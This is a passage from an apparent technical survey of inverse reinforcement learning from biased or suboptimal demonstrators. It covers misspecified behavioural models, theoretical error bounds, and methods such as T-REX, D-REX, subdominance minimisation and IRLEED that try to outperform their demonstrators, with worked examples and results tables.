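On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. However, with an optimal demonstrator, the networks earned less than 90% of the maximum reward, while an exact planner earned 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise. With noise, the exact planner sometimes earned less than 10%, so a fair comparison would need an exact planner that allows for noise.

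The mazes also made it easy to do well with a wrong model of the demonstrator. A learner that wrongly assumed optimality did nearly as well with most of the noise-free biased demonstrators as with the optimal one. Shah and colleagues suggest that these demonstrators usually reached the best square eventually, and that a learner needs to know little more than where that square is to earn a high score. Misreading a bias would probably do more harm in an environment with no single best place to stop.

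One version of the experiment left out the initial training on an optimal agent. This version predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that included the training. But the rewards it inferred earned only 3% of the maximum, so choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would have meant choosing the useless reward.

The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong. Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different habits and shortcuts in different domains, so what a learner infers about how someone plans routes may not apply to how they manage their finances.

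### What a known bias can reveal

A demonstrator's bias can help a learner that understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who is stuck behind another car and may or may not care much about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead always merges between two other cars, so the learner can't tell from watching them how much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if they care little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot.

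There were four candidate rewards, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 25%. With demonstrations from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the learner's typical probability for the true reward was still 25%. It was 44% when the driver planned five steps ahead and 50% when the driver planned three. In each case, the learner was given the number of steps the driver planned ahead.

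Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be as large as we like. Boltzmann noise is one example. As with the three places, we can learn how much better one action is than another from how often someone errs, which we can never learn from a person who always chooses optimally.

They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 random environments, with 64 candidate rewards in each. After 30 observed steps, seven of the eight, at their most informative strength, revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, but many other strengths made inference harder. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) similarly shows that people's preferences are easier to identify when they have to decide under more uncertainty. A doctor who sees only clear-cut cases, for example, never shows how they weigh a false alarm against a missed diagnosis.

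The benefit of learning from a biased person depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed Boltzmann noise but the person was biased in some other way, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. The learner assumes they saw both and infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

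Even approximate knowledge of the demonstrator's bias often helped. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon.

All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that with real people they would have had no true reward to compare with the inferred one. They could have asked participants what they wanted, but interpreting the answers would have required assumptions about the biases they were studying.

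### Errors that are harmless for every reward

Simulations can cover only a few biases and rewards. Skalse and Abate prove which errors in the behavioural model are harmless whatever the demonstrator's reward is. They consider two standards for the inferred reward: whether its optimal policies are correct, and whether it ranks all policies correctly.

| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
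|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong entropy weight α |

If the learner assumes the wrong β, it gets only the scale of the rewards wrong, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The true β may even depend on the demonstrator's reward, so that people with more at stake are more careful, but it must be the same in every state. If a driver is more careful at junctions than on motorways, the whole ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

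The weaker guarantee, about the best policies, covers that driver as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. It doesn't cover Alice, because she takes the worse option at the turning 56% of the time.

Skalse and Abate expect more realistic models to tolerate errors no better. Suppose behaviour in a model changes smoothly with the reward, but halving all the rewards makes no difference. We could halve any reward repeatedly until it was almost zero without changing the behaviour. The model would therefore have to predict the same behaviour for every reward, and no learner could infer anything from it. Any useful smooth model must therefore be sensitive to the size of rewards, and the errors it would most naturally tolerate are errors about size.

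If the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, even the guarantee about the best policies fails for all three models. Suppose someone at Alice's turning has a constant discount factor of 0.7 per minute and the learner assumes 0.9. The donuts are one minute away and worth 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 points to them, while the cafe is three minutes away and worth 11 × 0.7³ = 3.8. If the learner knows the value of the donuts and the noise level, it infers that the cafe is worth 6.8 points instead of 11. It then plans with its own discount factor of 0.9 and recommends donuts, although the true reward would make the cafe worth 8.0 points and the donuts 5.4.

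If the true discount factor is 0.89, the learner infers 10.7 points for the cafe, which hardly matters. However, Skalse and Abate prove that no discount error is small enough to be safe for every reward if actions affect what happens next. On their 0-to-1 scale of how differently two rewards rank policies, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. Potential shaping can produce two rewards that fit the same behaviour at one discount factor but rank policies in nearly opposite ways at another, so the learner's answer must be far from at least one of them. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

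They also consider small errors in a model's predictions of behaviour, whatever the cause. A model is safe against these only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different behaviour, and they prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this property. Suppose one option is better than another by a thousandth of a point. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it 50.025% of the time. If it were worse by the same amount, they would choose it 49.975% of the time. The two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, but a very small error in the model could hide the difference in behaviour.

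Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this proof shows only that rewards very close to zero cause problems, and suggest excluding such rewards. That is reasonable if a tiny reward means the person hardly cares. But the learner measures rewards relative to the noise in the person's choices, so a tiny reward could also mean the person cares a great deal but chooses almost at random.

### When small errors stay small

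Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a worst case. They consider tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose policy is nearly identical to the one the learner's model predicts, but differs sharply from it in a very narrow range around each recorded action. All of the learner's evidence comes from these ranges, so its squared error can exceed half of the largest possible value.

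Real people's quirks don't arrange themselves around the data that someone happens to record. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that rule out such constructions. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ and assume that the demonstrations would identify the true values if the model were right. They also assume that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, under both the true policy and the model. Roughly speaking, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further can't make them switch back. The expected error then satisfies

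E ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and its probability under the model, averaged over the demonstrator's states and actions. A better model has a smaller D, which tightens the limit on the distance between the two rewards. Because the bound applies to the square of that distance, D must fall to a quarter to halve the limit.

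For some biases, there is also a limit on D itself. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, D is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. But even a small mistake can give a large limit. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 point, a true factor of 0.89 and an assumed one of 0.9, the limit is 3.6. At that limit, the demonstrator's actions could typically be almost 40 times less probable under the model than in reality. The theorem shows that better models help, but it hardly provides a useful margin of safety.

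The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards, while Skalse and Abate measure the difference between rankings. Rewards of plus and minus a thousandth of a point are almost the same by the first measure and opposites by the second. Hong and colleagues also rule out by assumption the ambiguity through which a slightly wrong discount factor can cause large errors in Skalse and Abate's proof. Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant when we already know the form of the reward and need to find only a few numbers.

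Their experiments were of this kind. In three small mazes, the learner had to infer the value of a goal from demonstrators who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too much about the near future. In the computer game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the landing pad's position from demonstrators who misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to play. In each case, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) looks more closely at demonstrators who are still learning, and its theory drops the usual assumption that their policy stays the same over time.

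Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to account properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models of the demonstrator, ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation. As the model came closer to the human play, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank steadily. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the bias was human and the game fixed the true goal. But the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's position, and its demonstrations came from the imitation program rather than the players.

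### Tests on human behaviour

More recent experiments use more people and richer tasks, but it is harder to know what their participants wanted. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people plan to the end of the task, but Kim and colleagues' model lets the number of steps they plan ahead change from moment to moment. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what participants did in episodes left out of the training data.

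| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 55% | 63% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Foresight varies from moment to moment | 65% | 72% |
| Copying actions, with no reward | 69% | 79% |

More realistic assumptions about foresight clearly improved prediction, although simple copying still predicted best. They changed the reward much less. The rewards from the new and the standard method correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. When Kim and colleagues trained their own method twice on the same data, the two rewards correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the model of foresight changed the reward only slightly more than retraining did. The standard reward may have been nearly right already, or both methods may make the same mistake, and we can't tell which from how accurately they predict actions.

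Unbiased people can also look biased in human data. Psychologists often measure bias by fitting a simple learning model to people's choices and checking whether good news changes their behaviour more than bad news does. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that this method can make a simulated learner look biased even when it follows the rules of probability perfectly. An IRL system that corrected for this apparent bias would be correcting a mistake the learner had not made.

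In some cases, observing a person's choices can't reveal whether they are biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. If the options succeed 80% of the time but the person overlooks half of their successes, they behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 40% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the real success rates can't tell the two apart, however many choices they see.

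Confirmation bias leads people to discount evidence against what they already believe. In one proposed experiment to detect it, the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a sufficiently biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test provably identifies the bias to any desired accuracy if the person is confident enough at the start, but it may not work for someone who overlooks successes. It has so far been tested only in simulations, and few people would want an assistant to sabotage their choices to find out how they think.

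Changes in the outside world offer a gentler test. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed research on how people choose routes and plan their days. They warn that a reward that reproduces current journeys may still poorly predict how people respond to a new toll or a closed road, and they found only limited evidence from actual interventions. Closing the donut shop on Alice's route would be one such intervention. She should then start walking to the nearer branch if donuts are what she wants, or start reaching the cafe if she was giving in to temptation.

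## Atari games and helicopter flight: learning to outperform the demonstrator

If a learner could tell which of Alice's visits to the donut shop were lapses, it could plan better lunches for her than she does. Much of the early work on IRL aimed only to do about as well as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method does this without finding out what the demonstrator wants, and the argument that shows it works also shows why it can't outperform the demonstrator.

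### Matching a list of features

Suppose Sam delivers parcels by van, and we record two features of each delivery: how many minutes it takes and how often Sam brakes hard. Sam averages 30 minutes and 4 hard brakes. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures one feature in state s, and the weights w are unknown. As with the mountain car, the expected reward of a policy π is then the same weighted sum of its feature totals:

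J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + …

Here μ₁(π) is the average total of the first feature that the policy collects, with later amounts discounted. Two policies with equal feature totals earn equal reward, whatever the weights. A learner that also averages 30 minutes and 4 hard brakes therefore does exactly as well as Sam, whether Sam cares mainly about speed or smooth driving.

The learner only needs to match the feature totals approximately. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), if the differences between the feature totals add up to at most ε, and no weight is larger than 1 in size, the two rewards differ by at most ε. For example, a learner that averages 31 minutes and 3.5 hard brakes is within 1.5 points of Sam.

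To find such a policy, the learner builds up a collection of policies, much as Ng and Russell's third algorithm does, by repeatedly looking for weights under which Sam beats every policy in it. When no weights give Sam more than a small advantage, the learner stops and mixes the policies so that their average totals come close to Sam's. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes few rounds and that the mixture performs almost as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, which the learner may never recover.

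The learner can match Sam's averages without driving like Sam. It might make half its deliveries recklessly, in 20 minutes with 8 hard brakes, and the other half timidly, in 40 minutes with none. If the list of features is complete, the learner still earns the same reward as Sam. But the guarantee doesn't cover anything missing from the list. If Sam's customers complain only about deliveries that take more than 35 minutes, the learner annoys half of them, while Sam may annoy nobody.

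It also doesn't help the learner do better than Sam. Suppose a side street would allow deliveries in 25 minutes with 2 hard brakes. Most people would call this an improvement, but the learner has no information about whether minutes and hard brakes are bad. Perhaps Sam enjoys long drives. Whenever a policy's totals differ from Sam's, some set of weights makes it worse than Sam's driving. Matching is therefore the only safe choice for a learner with no information about the weights, and it needs more information to beat the demonstrator.

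Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that if standard maximum entropy IRL treats several demonstrators as one expert, its policy earns exactly their average reward. Suppose a novice makes as many deliveries as Sam but averages 50 minutes and 10 hard brakes. The learned policy is then fitted to an average of 40 minutes and 7 hard brakes, which is worse than if it had been trained on Sam's data alone.

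Jan Leike and colleagues also argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. But when imitation does produce superhuman performance, they wrote, it is usually because the machine carries out human actions faster, more reliably and more consistently than people do.

This limit on matching behaviour does not apply to every use of an inferred reward. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* that we could optimise the reward that maximum entropy IRL infers from noisy demonstrations further than any demonstrator did. However, they find that this reward is very sensitive to a few poor demonstrations. It can also be wrong if the demonstrators' errors are consistent instead of random.

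### Several flawed flights, one intended flight

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) taught a helicopter to fly aerobatics better than its teacher. The teacher was Garett Oku, an expert radio-control pilot, and the helicopter was a model about four feet long, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*.

No pilot flies a perfect loop, but each attempt usually goes wrong in a different way. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) suggest that many imperfect flights may reveal the path the pilot was trying to fly. If the height at some point in the loop is off by about a metre each time, randomly too high or too low, the average of ten flights is off by about 30 centimetres.

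The pilot doesn't fly every loop at the same speed, so averaging the helicopter's position at each moment across the recordings would give a flattened loop that nobody intended. If one flight reaches the top after two seconds and another after three, then at two and a half seconds one helicopter is coming down while the other is still climbing. Coates and colleagues therefore treat each recording as a noisy version of one hidden path, stretched or squeezed in time. Their algorithm repeatedly aligns the flights with its current estimate of the path, then uses the aligned flights to improve the estimate. The aligned flights also show how the helicopter responds at each stage of the manoeuvre, which helps the controller follow the path.

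The method relies on the pilot's errors differing from flight to flight. If Oku drifted a metre to the left in every flip, the estimated path would drift too. The algorithm can correct some repeated errors with prior knowledge, for example that a helicopter flipping in place should stay in roughly the same spot.

Coates and colleagues report that the helicopter outperformed the demonstrations of its pilot, Oku, in all cases. It flew the first autonomous loops, tic-tocs and hurricane, as well as a complete airshow. This is a limited way of outperforming a demonstrator, because the helicopter flew the manoeuvres Oku was attempting and did not search for better ones.

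### Knowing which features are good

In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire assumed that the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. For Sam's deliveries, the learner would know that extra minutes and hard brakes are both bad. It then chooses the policy with the largest improvement over Sam under the least favourable weights:

maximise over π: the minimum over w of Σ_k w_k (Sam's total of feature k − π's total of feature k)

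The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For any policy, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature that improves least, so the learner looks for the policy whose smallest improvement is largest.

| Route | Minutes | Hard brakes | Smallest improvement on Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| Side streets | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Main road | 22 | 5 | −1 |

The ring road is the best single route. Taking the main road on one delivery in ten is slightly better, because it improves both averages by 2.6. If Sam's customers care mostly about speed, always taking the main road would have been better still, but the learner can't assume they do.

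The learner can always copy Sam, which gives an improvement of zero, so the guaranteed improvement is never negative. It is positive only if some policy is better than Sam's on every feature. If Sam already makes the best possible trade-off between speed and smoothness, the learner can only match that performance.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, note that the method needs hand-made features and must repeatedly solve the whole planning problem. It can also be hard to say whether a feature is good or bad. Leaving more space behind the car in front is good up to a point, but leaving 200 metres in city traffic is a nuisance. Units matter too. If we measured time in seconds, the learner would always take the ring road.

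### Ranked demonstrations

Someone who drives badly can often still tell a good drive from a bad one. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) presents T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method that uses demonstrations someone has ranked from worst to best. These rankings contain information that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour lacks. In the three-place example, comparing one trip to A with one trip to C would show which place was better, which even a thousand trips to B could not do.

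T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward r̂(s) to each state so that better-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. For two demonstrations i and j, with totals r̂(i) and r̂(j), the network's probability that j is better is

P(j better than i) = exp(r̂(j)) / (exp(r̂(i)) + exp(r̂(j)))

The training loss is the sum of −log P over all pairs in which j ranks higher. Suppose a robot's three demonstrations cover 1, 2 and 3 metres and are ranked by distance.

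| Pair | Probability of the correct order at 1 point per metre | Loss | Loss if all rewards are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m above 1 m | 73% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 m above 2 m | 73% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 m above 1 m | 88% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Total | | 0.75 | 2.08 |

A reward of 1 point per metre fits the ranking much better than a reward of zero, which standard IRL can never rule out. At 1 point per metre, a run of 10 metres would earn 10 points, although no demonstration went nearly that far. A reinforcement learner trained on this reward would therefore try to go further than 3 metres, whereas a learner that matched features would aim for the demonstrations' average of 2 metres.

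The network compares short excerpts from the demonstrations, usually 50 to 100 steps long, so a dozen demonstrations provide thousands of training pairs. For most Atari games, the excerpt from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the one from the worse demonstration, which encourages the network to give higher rewards to later stages of the game. The researchers also hid the score and the number of lives because the network could otherwise have learned to read the score.

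### Rankings made from noise

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum removed this requirement with D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation). D-REX first trains a program to copy the demonstrator, then has the copy play at different noise levels. At a noise level of 25%, for example, the copy takes a random action a quarter of the time. D-REX ranks the resulting games from least to most noisy and passes the ranking to T-REX.

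Suppose a robot imitating the demonstrator covers 3 metres without noise in its actions, 2 metres with some noise and 1 metre with a lot. The network learns to reward distance because noise reduces it. In effect, D-REX treats the demonstrator as a noisy version of someone better and extrapolates towards that better performance. Features that are equally common at all noise levels have little effect on the learned reward.

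This assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the behaviour worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum tested the second assumption in nine simulated tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. Ziebart and colleagues warn that such methods can do harm if most demonstrations are very poor.

D-REX also cannot correct consistent mistakes. If Alice turns into the donut shop more often than chance, adding noise to a copy of her behaviour makes these visits rarer. D-REX ranks the noisier walks lower, so it would infer that donuts are good.

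### Scores against the best demonstration

The demonstrations for the Atari tests came from partly trained game-playing programs. For T-REX, the researchers ranked these demonstrations by their true scores. The table compares the trained program's average score with the score of the best demonstration it learned from. D-REX learned from different and mostly better demonstrations, so the two methods' scores are not directly comparable.

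| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

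T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX in six of seven. These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods did, because in each case the researchers trained three programs and reported the best. Someone without access to the true score could not have known which one to pick.

The T-REX paper also tests the method on three simulated robots, whose task is to move forward as fast as possible. It first uses only the worst few demonstrations from a learning program, then repeats the test with better ones added. The table gives the distance travelled.

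| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

Trained on nine poor demonstrations, the simulated Hopper robot moved almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The simulated Ant, trained on forty demonstrations, did much worse than the best of them. D-REX scored 2,072 on Hopper, where the best demonstration scored 1,168, and 973 on HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 188.

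Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a pure imitation method, did even better than D-REX on Hopper, with 2,700 points. GAIL trains a program until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. An imperfect imitation can score above the demonstrator as well as below. But GAIL's objective does not reward outperforming the demonstrator, and it scored below the best demonstration in the other eight D-REX tasks.

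Brown and colleagues also used human demonstrations and human rankings. Trained on recordings of novices' games, ranked by score, T-REX outscored the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600).

In a separate test, online workers watched pairs of games played by the programs and chose the better one. The majority choice agreed with the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Twelve demonstrations require at most 66 comparisons, although several workers judged each pair. An earlier method used 3,400 comparisons during training and beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations were far better.

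T-REX can work without a ranking if the demonstrations come from a learner in the process of improving, because it can treat later attempts as better than earlier ones. Trained this way on the worst nine demonstrations, the HalfCheetah covered 51.4 metres, slightly more than with the true ranking.

### How extrapolation fails

A ranking doesn't show why one demonstration is better than another. Suppose the robot that covered 1, 2 and 3 metres leaned forward by 5, 10 and 15 degrees on average. A reward of 1 point for every 5 degrees of lean gives each demonstration the same score as 1 point per metre, so it fits the ranking equally well, with the same loss of 0.75. A robot trained to maximise the distance reward would try to run further than 3 metres, but one trained to maximise the lean reward would fall over, because lying flat at 90 degrees would earn 18 points.

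Something similar may have happened in Pong. T-REX learned to prefer long games in which neither side won or lost decisively. Because the demonstrators were losing, dragging out the game still raised the score from −6 to −2, which is listed as a success in the table. D-REX's best demonstration was a 14-point win, but its learner lost by 9.5 points. Even a program that received a reward of one for every moment it stayed in the game did better than D-REX.

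In Q*bert, the T-REX program learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Yet the reward T-REX learned for the game matched the true scores poorly. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX beat its demonstrators in seven of the eight games, but its learned reward extrapolated accurately in only five. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the program learned the aim.

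The games T-REX failed at, such as Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, involve mazes and several competing goals. A player in Hero has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. A dozen ranked playthroughs probably can't show how much each of these contributes to the result.

Brown, Goo and Niekum prove a condition that guarantees improvement over the demonstrator's average:

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

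All rewards here are true rewards. The term ε_Φ is the largest difference between the feature totals of the learner's policy and those of the best policy. The condition assumes that the absolute values of the learned weights add up to at most 1. If γ = 0.99 and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01 points, the last term is 2 points. If the error can reach 0.1 points, the last term is 20 points. A demonstrator who earns 85 of a possible 100 points can be beaten by at most 15, so in the second case the learner is not guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator.

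The better the demonstrator, the more accurate the learned reward has to be. The condition also depends on the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration reached. A program looking for higher rewards may explore these states, and it will favor those whose reward the network has overestimated. We can't check the learned reward in these states using the demonstrations alone.

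### Beating each demonstration on every feature

Ziebart and colleagues try to make the learner do better than each demonstration on every feature, rather than extrapolate from a ranking. Like Syed and Schapire, they assume the learner knows whether more or less of each feature is better, but they compare the learner with each demonstration separately instead of with the demonstrators' average. If a delivery takes less time than one of Sam's and involves less hard braking, it is better however Sam weighed the two that day, even if Sam cares more about speed on some days than on others.

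Often no policy can beat every demonstration in this way. The learner therefore minimises a measure of how far it falls short, called subdominance:

subdominance = Σ_k max(0, α_k (learner's cost k − demonstrator's cost k) + 1)

Each α_k sets how much feature k counts, and the 1 means that the learner must outperform the demonstrator by a margin. For example, α could be 0.5 for minutes and 1 for hard brakes, and the learner could take 26 minutes and brake hard 3 times.

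| Demonstration | Contribution of minutes | Contribution of hard brakes | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam: 30 minutes, 4 hard brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A faster driver: 24 minutes, 6 hard brakes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A novice: 50 minutes, 10 hard brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the faster driver influences what the learner does next, by pushing it to save time. The novice has no effect, but would have made a learner that matched averages perform worse. In a test of moving a computer cursor to a target, the learner beat 78% of human demonstrations on every feature. Maximum entropy IRL beat 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed poor demonstrations.

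*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) uses subdominance to train a policy directly, without inferring a reward. It starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people facing a difficult task often satisfice, meaning they settle for a result that is good enough. A beginner playing Lunar Lander may be happy to land without crashing, even if the landing is slow and jerky. The beginner should also accept behaviour that is at least as good as that landing on every relevant feature, even though the beginner's exact standard is unknown.

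The table shows average true scores for the main version of their method and for the standard version of T-REX. The first five rows use demonstrations from partly trained programs, and the last uses recordings of non-experts playing with a game controller.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Focused satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 199 | 198 |
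| Lunar Lander | 113 | 284 | −171 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 20 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −569 | 193 |

Focused satisficing beat the average demonstration in every task, but it beat the best one only in Cartpole and HalfCheetah. It had the advantage of a hand-made list of relevant features. When T-REX learned its reward from the same features, its Lunar Lander score with the programs' demonstrations rose from −171 to 195. Its Hopper score rose to 2,657, higher than any version of focused satisficing achieved.

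A method can also score highly while behaving in ways a demonstrator would reject. In Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly but let the cart slide around much more than the demonstrators had. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues also measured how often each method beat a demonstration on every feature, relative to how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. The ratio for T-REX was 0.04 in Cartpole and zero in the other four tasks where the demonstrators were programs, while the ratio for focused satisficing ranged from 1.03 to 2.64. This measure favours focused satisficing, which was designed to optimise it, but the sliding cart suggests that it captures something the score leaves out.

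### Demonstrators of unequal skill

When demonstrations come from several people, differences between them can replace a ranking. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, assumes that everyone pursues the same true reward but misjudges it in their own way. It models each person's behavior with the maximum causal entropy model, using the reward as that person sees it and their own β, which measures their precision.

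The method estimates the shared reward together with the demonstrators' misjudgements and precisions, and gives more weight to precise demonstrators. It requires each demonstration to be labelled with who produced it, but doesn't require information about how skilled each demonstrator is.

Without a further restriction, the model could fit all the demonstrations by setting the shared reward to zero and giving each person a private reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large misjudgements. If one driver overvalues speed and another undervalues it, the penalty tends to place the shared reward between theirs. If both overvalue speed by the same amount, the shared reward will overvalue it too.

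In Lunar Lander, with imprecise demonstrators who also misjudged the reward, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while a standard method scored 0.68 times as much. With high-quality demonstrators, IRLEED brought no clear benefit. In the Hopper task, with one expert demonstration and two poor ones, IRLEED did better than the standard method but worse than learning from the expert alone. The researchers don't prove that IRLEED recovers the true reward, and they examined the inferred reward only in a small grid world.

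*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that all demonstrators mix optimal behaviour with the same kind of suboptimal behaviour, in different proportions. Its program learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action. An action that is common among some demonstrators and rare among others is probably typical of either skilled or unskilled behaviour, but the data can't show which. This resembles the problem of Nora and her exact opposite, and here a single answer from an expert can resolve it. In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal part of the data, even when no demonstrator behaved optimally more than 15% of the time. The mixture assumption doesn't hold if bad habits differ from person to person.

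In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, rather than a model of how people make mistakes. Suppose the limit for Sam is 20 points, and the best policy would earn 100 points under some candidate reward. That reward is ruled out if Sam would earn only 70 under it, but remains possible if Sam would earn 85. The feasible reward set contains the rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator. All candidates must have the same overall size, because otherwise the learner could make any reward pass by shrinking it.

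Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no single demonstrator is close to optimal. For this to happen, the demonstrators must be varied enough to rule out each seriously wrong reward, and the limits must be close to their actual shortfalls. A ranking may not help here, because two demonstrators with different specialities can be equally good overall.

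They tested this in a grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, so adding demonstrators increased their collective knowledge without making any of them better. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the maximum under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy IRL, it hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550.

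A small shortfall doesn't prove that a reward is useful, because a reward that is equal everywhere has a shortfall of zero and also belongs to the feasible set. The method therefore chooses the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse, so it needs that policy as well as the limits. People may not know how far a demonstrator falls short, which makes the limits hard to set. Limits that are too strict exclude the true reward, while looser ones can leave many wrong rewards in the set. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance.

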